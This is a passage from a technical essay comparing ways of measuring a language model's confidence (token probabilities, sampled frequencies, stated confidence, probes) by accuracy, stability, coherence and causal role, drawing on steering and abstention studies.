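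But the same probe couldn't predict whether the inserted error would spoil the final answer, where its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. The probe tracked only whether an earlier result was wrong, so it was not a better measure of the model's confidence in its final answer. The comparison with output scores also gave the probe an advantage, because the researchers had trained it on labeled examples of inserted errors.

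It is also unclear whether the models used the information that the probe detected. In one test, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the earlier step when the probe raised an alarm. Alarms fell from 96–100% of the altered problems to 32–39%, but the final answers didn't become more accurate. They claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model acts on it, and in that sense "knowing" in the title overstates the evidence.

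### Predicting errors from outside

The main objection to the argument from accuracy is that a signal can predict errors from information the model never uses, as the probe for obscure rivers illustrated. Similarly, a doctor may predict a patient's mistakes about having taken her pills better than she can, because he knows how often patients with failing memories are wrong about this, but his estimate is not her credence.

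Another language model can predict whether a model's answers are correct better than the model's own confidence does. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict from a question alone whether Llama 3 70B would answer it correctly. Llama's own predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B's were right 78.2% of the time. The researchers also trained a much smaller Qwen model on the past answers of eight models. On the exam benchmark MMLU, its AUROC for Llama 3 70B's answers was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. If accuracy alone decided which signal counted as Llama's degree of belief, we would have to use the Qwen model's predictions instead of Llama's own confidence.

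In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain information about its correctness that other models' activations lack. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models given the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, so a probe could do well by recognizing questions that are hard for all of them.

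The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's did, perhaps because they reflect whether the model has recalled the fact. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two trivia datasets, and absent on math problems. A probe may therefore get most of its accuracy from detecting how difficult the question is, and a little from information specific to the model when the model has to remember something.

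### Accuracy together with use

A defender of the argument can reply that the doctor's estimate is irrelevant because the patient doesn't use it. If she heard it, believed it and checked her pill box because of it, it would become part of her own thinking. In the same way, accuracy counts as evidence of a credence when the model relies on the accurate state to decide what to do. If a model withholds an answer because some internal state is low, and that state is usually low when the answer is wrong, then the state's accuracy helps explain why the model's choices succeed. Neither answer length nor another model's prediction has been shown to guide a model's choices in this way.

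This reply requires less accuracy than the original argument. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, a representation has to be reasonably accurate, not the most accurate predictor available. A less accurate signal can therefore be the better candidate for the model's confidence if the model uses it more. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that stated confidence helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probabilities, which better separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence may even predict that decision better than it predicts correctness.

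Accuracy can still count against a signal. The small vision-language model stated a confidence of about 0.9 whether it was right or wrong, while its token probabilities separated most right answers from wrong ones. Its computations evidently distinguished the two cases, so the stated number was a poor report of that difference. But accuracy isn't enough to decide between two signals that both carry information. If the probe that gave 0.45 for the Limpopo answer has a good record, someone planning a trip should check a map, even though the model stated 0.90. That record doesn't show whether the model itself doubts the answer, which depends on whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

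## Stability and coherence as reasons to prefer one signal

Unlike accuracy, stability and coherence can be tested on questions whose answers aren't known. Both are standards that a credence is supposed to meet. A person's credence in rain, for example, shouldn't depend on whether someone asks "Will it rain?" or "Is it going to rain?" If only one of a model's confidence signals met both standards, that would be a reason to prefer it.

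### Staying put and moving

A confidence signal is stable if it stays the same under changes that carry no evidence about the answer, such as rewording the question, reordering the options, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal, or running the model again. It should still change in response to evidence. If a user pastes in an atlas entry that places the mouth of the Limpopo in Mozambique, the model's confidence in that answer should rise.

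Stability alone is easy to achieve. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer is perfectly stable, because no rewording changes its number, but evidence such as an atlas entry doesn't change it either.

Xia and colleagues therefore scored ten confidence methods on both kinds of behavior. For robustness, they put each question to a model with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept the versions that led to equivalent answers. The score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across those versions, averaged over questions. For stability, they drew ten answers to a single prompt and made the same calculation for the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity compares that group with the smallest one:

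sensitivity = average of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

D is the average difference in confidence between an answer from the first group and an answer from the second. If a model gives 0.8 to every answer that means Mozambique and 0.3 to every one that means South Africa, its sensitivity on that question is 0.5.

A simulation shows why a signal should be judged on more than one of these scores. An estimator that based its confidence only on each question's known difficulty, not on the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, an AUROC of 0.83 and a perfect stability of 1.00, but a sensitivity of 0.00. An estimator that gave 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, but its stability was only 0.72.

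The real tests covered 11 models and four sets of open-ended questions. The table gives the range across the four sets for five of the methods.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
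| Probe at the end of the question, P(IK) | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No method did best on everything, and more stable methods tended to be less sensitive (rank correlation −0.80). Stated confidence behaved much like a model that always says 100%. Its average sensitivity was 0.084 when the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.089 when only one was right. For P(True), the averages were 0.231 and 0.347.

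Despite these averages, confidence varied widely on some questions. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five. The answer-end probe gave 0.07 to "Concave lens" and 1.00 to "Concave" as answers to the same question, perhaps because it uses only the last token's hidden state. Stated confidence also looked steadier because the ten instructions varied only the request for an answer. When Xia and colleagues varied the request for confidence instead, the robustness of stated confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

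The scores also depend on the scale of each signal. One of the ten methods rescales token-probability confidence, squeezing the values together without changing the order of the answers. On science questions, this left the AUROC at 0.68, raised stability from 0.92 to 0.98 and cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04. Since rescaling alone made this signal look more stable, stated confidence may score high partly because its values cluster near the top of the scale. Low sensitivity isn't always a fault, since two rival answers can deserve the same confidence.

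All ten instructions asked for a brief answer, so they did not include the change that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment, from a bare question to a request for a short guess.

### Temperature and sampling rules

Xia and colleagues left out sampled-answer frequency because their scores already rely on comparing several samples. Frequency has its own stability problem because the person running the model can change it by adjusting the temperature, without changing the question or the model. Keeling and Street argue that a model's credences, if it has any, should be encoded in its weights, whereas temperature is an outside setting. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that users typically adjust temperature by hand to make text seem more or less varied.

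The sampling rule, like the temperature, affects how often samples agree. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Suppose each answer to the Limpopo question is a single token, and a model gives "Mozambique" a probability of 0.61 and "South Africa" 0.39. With p set to 0.6, top-p sampling keeps only "Mozambique", so all the samples agree.

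Keeling and Street offer a reply to their own objection. The temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary, because training adjusted the weights until the probabilities at that temperature predicted text well. Sampling from the whole vocabulary (top-p with p = 1) also adds no distortion.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect frequencies sampled in this way to match accuracy, at least in models trained only to predict text. This training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on two-answer questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would cut this to 0.673. If the adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have made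 it. But to make it, the model must be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. Applying this result to real models rests on a conjecture, which they tested.

One study included more than 650 experiments, each with 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and answers grouped by meaning. Models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. This no longer held when models reasoned before answering. On grade-school math, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so its frequency understated how likely it was to be correct.

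Later training often made the frequencies too high. In one family derived from Mistral 7B, a version also trained on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but one further trained on preferences between answers was not. Rewards may have this effect because rewarding right answers favors repeating the best guess. For example, if a model's best guess between two answers is right 60% of the time, a model that gives it in 60% of samples is right 52% of the time, while one that always gives it is right 60% of the time.

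Other studies support this. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, narrows the range of its outputs and makes it worse at predicting text, as does lowering the temperature below 1. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised the calibration error of six models by 13.1% on average. Adding the formatting that marks chat turns raised it by another 2.74%, although the formatting carries no evidence about the answer.

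Keeling and Street's reply therefore only partly holds after later training. Temperature 1 is still the setting that adds no distortion of its own, but the weights no longer encode only an estimate of what text comes next. A student who is 60% sure of an exam answer will write the same answer every time she takes the exam. Similarly, a model trained on rewards may repeat an answer because it has become more confident or because repeating its best guess earns more reward, and we can't tell which from how often it gives that answer.

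Using a different temperature can't reliably undo the change. Temperature only flattens or sharpens a model's existing probability distribution, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes, so it can't restore the rank of an answer that later training has pushed down. Researchers can instead use temperature scaling, which *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) favors over fixed temperatures. This method sets the temperature using questions with known answers, so the argument for it again rests on accuracy.

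### Credences that add up

Coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, requires credences in a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. Credences in mutually exclusive answers should sum to no more than 1.

Suppose a model rates three answers in separate prompts and states a confidence of 0.9 that the Limpopo reaches the sea in Mozambique, 0.6 in South Africa and 0.5 in Tanzania. If these numbers were fair prices for tickets that pay $1 when the answer is right, all three tickets would cost $2. At most one can pay out, so anyone who bought them all would be certain to lose at least $1. Dividing each number by the total of 2.0 gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which removes the sure loss but also halves the confidence in Mozambique.

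Coherence alone is no better than stability alone, since a model that gave 1 to Tanzania and 0 to every other country would be coherent. Some signals are also automatically coherent within a single prompt. The sampled frequencies of rival answers always sum to 1 because each sample counts once, and the softmax keeps the total probability of different answers to the same prompt from exceeding 1. Testing whether these signals are coherent therefore requires comparisons across prompts.

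Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) ran such comparisons in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, mainly on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers to each of 1,500 hard factual questions and added up the model's confidence in the distinct answers. The total differed from 1 by an average of 5.055 for stated confidence and 4.132 for P(True). A total below 1 can differ from 1 by at most 1, so the typical totals must have been around 6 and 5.

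Another test used two-step questions, such as "In which country was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. On average, sampled frequency differed from that product by 0.257 and P(True) by 0.268. Stated confidence differed by only 0.060, but mostly because it was nearly always close to 1, which made the product close to 1 as well.

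Another of their tests is less convincing. They expected confidence not to fall once the model learned the right answer to the first step, but sampled frequency fell on 31.0% of questions. Matta and colleagues count this as incoherence, but a coherent person can also become less sure after learning the right answer. Suppose a man is 95% sure that Steven Spielberg directed a film, and knows Spielberg was born in the United States. If he learns that the director was someone he has never heard of, he should become less confident about where the director was born.

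Rewording a question changed the sampled frequency by 0.163 on average. Chance explains part of this change, since two batches of 16 samples with a true frequency of 0.8 would differ by about 0.11 on average. But across six models, a similar difference grew from 0.438 to 0.508 as the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, and chance alone would have made it shrink. Matta and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which by Keeling and Street's reasoning also distorted the frequencies.

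Matta and colleagues acknowledge that even a clear violation of coherence may mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the signal does not reflect them accurately.

Small violations of coherence probably matter little. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the pairs of probability distributions tested were exactly coherent. But the typical change needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for city locations, 5.2 for uses of medicines and 6.2 for word definitions.

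*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The models' coherence varied about 4.5-fold, and persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the model's judgment was wrong.

### Correcting for suggestibility

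Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, used incoherence to correct a model's confidence. They suspected that models are suggestible, meaning that a model that has little information about a claim is more likely to accept it just because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to his being born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. They added that this may not be strictly irrational, because each prompt mentions a different year and the mention could count as evidence.

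Their correction assumes that the model has a hidden, coherent confidence, and that suggestibility multiplies it by the same factor for every rival answer. The hidden confidences sum to 1, so the sum of the reported ones gives the factor:

corrected confidence = reported confidence / max(1, total for the answer and its rivals)

The model generates rival answers, called distractors, and rates each in a separate prompt. If one prompt contained them all, the model could make the ratings add up by simple arithmetic. A second, smaller model then gives less weight to distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.

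To check for suggestibility, Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3 8B 1,000 trivia questions. If the model's confidence had reflected its lack of knowledge, its total confidence across the rival answers should have been lower on questions it got wrong, but the mean and median totals were higher. The test used wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertainty, though a model can also be uncertain and right.

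The paper calls the signal "verbalized confidence", but most of its tests used P(True). The table shows ECE and then AUROC. Methods that need several model calls had a budget of ten.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, trivia | GPT-4.1, harder factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 |
| P(True), corrected | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.164, 0.729 |
| Sampled-answer frequency | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 |
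| Average of corrected P(True) and frequency | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 |

Averaging the two signals helped because they often favored different answers. Qwen3 8B gave its highest rating to the answer it was most likely to generate on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. The average also beat sampled frequency alone, measured over 100 samples.

The correction worked less well on numbers that GPT-4.1 wrote out. Asking for ten guesses with probabilities in one reply gave an ECE of 0.338 and an AUROC of 0.632. Rating the same guesses separately and correcting the ratings lowered the ECE to 0.213 but didn't improve the ranking (AUROC 0.607).

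### Is a corrected signal still the model's own?

A corrected reading can be as genuine as a raw one. If a kitchen scale always shows 50 grams too much, subtracting 50 gives the true weight. This works because someone can check the scale against a known weight, but nobody can check a model's hidden confidence this way.

The answer also depends on how suggestibility works. If it adds the same amount to each rating instead of multiplying each by the same factor, the ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 are each too high by 1/3, and the corrected confidence in Mozambique is 0.57, not 0.45. Both corrected sets sum to 1, so coherence can't decide between them. Better calibration could favor one, but accuracy alone doesn't make a number the model's credence.

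Part of the correction also comes from a second model, which judges which distractors overlap. Without those judgments, the ECE of the corrected score for Qwen3 8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358. Wang and Stengel-Eskin want calibrated confidence and use words like "believes" as shorthand for what a model is able to say, so they don't need the corrected score to be a credence. To show that 0.45 was the model's own confidence, researchers would need evidence that the model relies on something like it, for instance when it decides whether to answer.

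### The four signals compared

| Signal | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | Steady across similar instructions, but not between a bare question and a request for a short guess | Rival answers to one prompt can't exceed 1 in total; P(True) in separate prompts often does |
| Sampled-answer frequency | Changes with wording, temperature and sampling rule; no scores from Xia and colleagues | Rivals sum to 1 automatically, but two-step questions break the product rule |
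| Stated confidence | Steadiest under rewording, but barely reacts to a different answer | Rivals summed to about 6 in one model |
| Probe readout | Depends on where the probe reads and what it predicts | Not in Matta and colleagues' tests; some earlier probes failed on negated sentences |

The evidence has large gaps. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Matta and colleagues tested all four signals, and both used open-ended questions, so they couldn't test the effect of option order. There is the least evidence on coherence for probes, even though researchers can apply a probe to a statement and its negation without knowing which is true.

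On present evidence, neither stability nor coherence is enough to choose one signal. The signals that score best often do so for reasons other than good judgment. Stated confidence is stable because it is nearly always high, P(IK) is stable because it is computed without the answer, and sampled frequencies sum to 1 because of how researchers count them. Failures are more informative. If a model's stated confidences in rival answers sum to 6, they can't all be credences that a coherent believer holds at once. Either stated confidence doesn't match the model's credences, or each prompt changes those credences, or the model has no single credence to report.

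## Which signal has a causal role inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a model to rely on a representation when it produces its output. A representation can be accurate, stable and coherent without meeting this standard. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge can be accurate and steady, and can predict when the engine will stop, but pushing the needle up doesn't add fuel, so it won't keep the engine running. The needle does affect the engine when a driver reads it and decides to fill up.

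A confidence signal predicts a model's behavior if the model acts differently when the signal is high than when it is low. An internal state causes behavior if changing only that state changes what the model does. A signal is merely a readout of that state if it depends on the state but changing the signal alone would not change the behavior.

Most confidence signals can't cause the behavior they predict, because the model never receives them. A sampled-answer frequency is a count over many runs, so no single run contains it. A probe's output exists only in the researchers' program. A confidence number that the model states can affect what it does next if the number stays in the conversation, but researchers often ask for it in a separate conversation. Token probabilities come closest to being a cause, because they determine which token the program picks, but later steps receive the chosen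 token and the hidden states behind it, not the probability. Researchers looking for a causal role therefore mostly need to look for internal states and the signals that best reveal them.

### What steering and mediation analysis can show

To find a cause, researchers have to intervene. In activation steering, they add a direction v to the hidden state h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push is along v or against it. Researchers often compute v as the average hidden state on high-confidence examples minus the average on low-confidence examples. If adding v makes the model decline fewer questions, a later part of the network responds to that direction.

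The direction that best reveals a property may not be the best one for changing it, so an accurate probe may rely on a direction with little causal effect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on truthfulness in which steering along the direction a classifier had learned worked less well than steering along a simple difference between averages.

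Steering can also work without recreating a state that the model normally uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the answers shuffled, then added a vector at one layer to favor correct translation. The vector achieved 82% of the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at that layer and every later one. But it was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer, and when scaled down to the size of that difference, it achieved only 2%. In a Qwen model, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical difference, and three other vectors of the same length, including one built for a different task, worked better.

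Shih and colleagues also demonstrated a case in which an internal state affected a model's output. They trained a model to track its position through a series of moves and write down each position. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current position but not the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered position 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the next move, the resulting position changed to match.

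A similar test for confidence would combine steering with different cutoffs. Suppose an edit lowers a model's internal confidence in an answer from 75% to 55%. If the model is told to answer only above 60%, it should now abstain. With a 40% cutoff it should still answer, and with an 80% cutoff it should abstain both before and after the edit. A steering vector that only raised the model's general tendency to abstain could also increase abstention at the 40% cutoff.

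Researchers use mediation analysis to try to identify how an intervention works. Suppose a drug reduces strokes, perhaps by lowering blood pressure. Researchers estimate how much the drug lowers blood pressure (a) and how much each unit of reduction in blood pressure reduces strokes among people on the same dose (b). The product ab estimates the part of the drug's effect that runs through blood pressure. This estimate can be wrong if something else, such as diet, affects both blood pressure and strokes. The mediator and the outcome must also be separate things. If doctors diagnosed strokes from blood pressure readings, the analysis would show a strong pathway whether or not the drug prevented strokes.

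### The four-phase study of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) applies both methods to a model's decision to withhold an answer. Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues tested four models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models did not reason before answering.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it by temperature scaling. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-class scale. In the second phase, they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

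OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers modeled its choices as:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that a linear probe uses, and confidence is the token-probability confidence from the first phase. In the fitted model, GPT-4o's indifference point, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77% confidence. Ten more points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The 77% figure is uncertain, because the coefficients for a version without a difficulty term imply an indifference point of 56% (2.746/4.871).

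Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text. But confidence alone left much of the model's abstention behavior unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means a perfect fit.

The other three models also abstained more when their first-phase confidence was lower.

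| Model | Abstention rate | Indifference point | AUROC for correctness, token probability | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | Correlation between the two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.43 |

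Adding either signal to the other improved predictions of abstention. With the control variables included, the fit for Gemma was 0.143 with token-probability confidence, 0.175 with stated confidence and 0.207 with both.

The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could edit. The model abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. As abstention fell, accuracy on the questions it answered dropped from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it was attempting almost every question.

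The researchers then used mediation analysis to ask how steering had worked. Steering could shift probability from the abstention option to the real answers, which they called confidence redistribution. It could also change the decision rule, meaning how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. On a logit scale, one unit of steering had a total effect of −0.82. Redistribution contributed −0.55 (67%) and the changed rule −0.22 (26%).

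A direct effect of −0.32 remained, which is 39% of the total. Added to the 67% and 26% for the two routes, this makes about 132%, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. The researchers note that effects on a logit scale don't have to sum exactly.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence privately and to answer only if it exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more at higher thresholds, and its first-phase confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. One extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold, whereas it would offset one point in a model that compared the two directly. Gemma mostly failed to follow the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. For Gemma, one extra point of confidence offset 0.66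 points of threshold.

### Is the mediation result built in?

The steering direction may contain more than confidence. To build it, the researchers ranked the questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase by this margin:

m = (highest probability of a real answer) − (probability of abstaining)

They subtracted the average activations for 25 low-margin questions from those for 25 high-margin questions. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average confidence of 0.64 and abstention had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model came close to abstaining. The groups therefore differed in both confidence and how close the model was to choosing option 5, which was abstention. A direction that represented general caution or a preference for the digit 5 would also separate them.

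The researchers chose these examples because, they argue, a steering vector should come from the context in which they apply it, so that it captures confidence as the model uses it in the decision. This is a reasonable way to find a vector that works, but it makes the vector harder to interpret. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* weakens this objection for a later model, Gemma 4 31B, because directions from activations recorded before any mention of abstaining still shifted its abstention rate.

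A more serious problem is that the mediator, the change in the margin m that steering produces, comes from the same five probabilities as the outcome. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every real answer, which means whenever m was negative. If m starts at 0.12 for a question and steering lowers it by more than 0.12, Gemma abstains by definition.

An intervention that has nothing to do with confidence could produce the same result. Without steering, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.37 and abstention 0.25, which leaves 0.38 for the other three answers. Suppose an edit only doubles the weight of the digit 5, the abstention option. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, abstention rises to 0.40 and the best answer falls to 0.30. The margin drops from 0.12 to −0.10, so the model abstains. In the mediation analysis,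 this would count as confidence moving from the answers to abstention, even though the best answer's probability relative to the other answers has not changed.

The fourth phase gives a reason for the same worry. When the prompt included a threshold and the option to abstain, the probability GPT-4o gave to its best real answer had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention. The researchers concluded that this probability already reflected the decision, so they used first-phase confidence instead. The mediator in the third phase also relies on probabilities measured when the model could abstain.

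The researchers repeated the mediation analysis with controls for difficulty, and redistribution still accounted for about 71% of the effect. These controls account for the possibility that easy questions respond differently to steering, but they don't address the overlap between mediator and outcome. The 26% attributed to a "changed rule" is also hard to interpret. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable option, so this share can only reflect a change in the statistical relationship between the best answer's probability and abstention.

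The steering experiment still shows that a state in Gemma's middle layers affects abstention, and that the effect grows steadily with stronger steering. It doesn't show that this state is confidence, and the 67% shouldn't count as further evidence that it is. A better mediator would be something measured separately from the choice to abstain, such as the model's stated confidence in an answer under the same steering but without the option to abstain.

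### What the first-phase measurements establish

The first-phase results don't have this problem. The researchers recorded them before offering an abstention option, and the models didn't see the results later. If a low rating in one prompt predicts abstention in another, the most plausible explanation is that similar internal states arise in both. The match is imperfect, because Gemma's original choice was still its top choice among the real answers on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those it declined.

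The researchers also looked for the source of the two signals in Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. Probes on those activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-probability confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than token probabilities did, and 45 points more of the variance in token-probability confidence than stated confidence did. The researchers found neither signal when they ran the same test at the end of the question, before the options, so the information appeared only as the model read the options.

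The result for token probabilities is not very surprising, because the network computes the answer's probability from the activations at this position, so they must contain at least as much information as the probability does. Stated confidence is a better test because the model gave it later, in a different prompt that included its answer, but a probe could still predict part of it before the model had answered.

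The same activations contained information about abstention that neither signal captured. After the researchers removed what both signals could predict, the activations still predicted second-phase abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Also controlling for the probabilities of all four options lowered this only to 0.75. An estimate of correctness from the same activations added nothing (0.51), so the extra information was not about which answers were right.

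These results are correlations, and a shared cause could explain some of them. A model might give low ratings to questions about minor award winners and also decline to answer them, even if neither behavior depends on a state of doubt. The control for topic was incomplete because its ten components captured only 23% of the variation in how a separate language model represented the questions. Still, in the first phase, stated confidence and token probabilities each carried information about the later decision that the other lacked, which makes it hard to treat either signal as the only route to abstention.

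### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models make many decisions that could depend on confidence, such as whether to check an answer again. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with 32 billion parameters. In 84–89% of the reasoning traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so about five to nine times on average before stopping.

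At each proposal, the researchers added an unfinished sentence that the model completed by rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They then added or subtracted each direction at the end of a proposal and measured how likely the next word was to be a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". They also measured how each direction affected the confidence rating. The table gives the difference between steering down and steering up.

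| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Confidence rating, confidence direction | Confidence rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as a direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little effect on the ratings. One explanation is that confidence comes earlier in the process and influences both the rating and the decision to backtrack, whereas the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words. When translated into vocabulary, Olmo's confidence direction ran from words like "questionable" to "flawless". The negative end of the commitment direction produced words like "However"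 and "But".

This experiment avoids the circularity in the abstention study because the researchers built the direction from one behavior and tested it on another. The push they used was also a plausible size, as large as the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases.

When Cheng and colleagues resumed the reasoning after an early proposal and steered confidence continuously, raising it shortened the rest of the reasoning by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer proposals, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. When they steered from the very start, Olmo's accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model became too sure of its early steps.

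It is less clear whether the models normally rely on this direction, and the researchers say that steering alone can't show this. Without steering, the activations' position along the direction had a rank correlation with commitment of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen, but 0.00 in the DeepSeek model, where steering worked just as well. The position did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. The models also sometimes stopped while still in doubt, remarking on how much time they had already spent, so high confidence may be enough to make a model commit but isn't necessary.

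In Olmo and Qwen, the internal direction was more closely related to commitment than the rating was. The difference was largest in traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the ratings were almost unrelated to commitment (0.09 and −0.03) but the internal direction was still related to it (0.36 and 0.58). The researchers had used ratings to find the direction, but it carried information that individual ratings lacked.

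Written confidence can also affect what a model does next. When Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence that confidently restated the answer, the models were more likely to end their reasoning soon afterwards. A neutral restatement produced 39–67% of that increase, so repetition explains part of the effect and the confident wording explains the rest.

### Stopping early and changing an answer

Early stopping is weaker evidence, because in many systems something other than the model makes the decision. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a probe that estimates whether each intermediate answer is correct, and a program that cuts off the reasoning once the estimate passes a threshold. *LYNX* (2025) uses a similar probe at certain cue words and leaves the model unchanged. In both systems, the probe's output stops the reasoning only because engineers built the system to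 act on it. If the model would have kept reasoning after the probe's estimate was close to certainty, it evidently wasn't making full use of the information that the probe found.

Changes of mind come from the model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded the token probability of the answer. In a second prompt, they reported the answer and accuracy of another model, which was fictional so that they could choose both freely. They also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer.

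Bayes' rule says how far such advice should move the model. Suppose it has a confidence of 0.75 in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The new confidence should be:

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. In the experiments, the models gave opposing advice far more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't justify.

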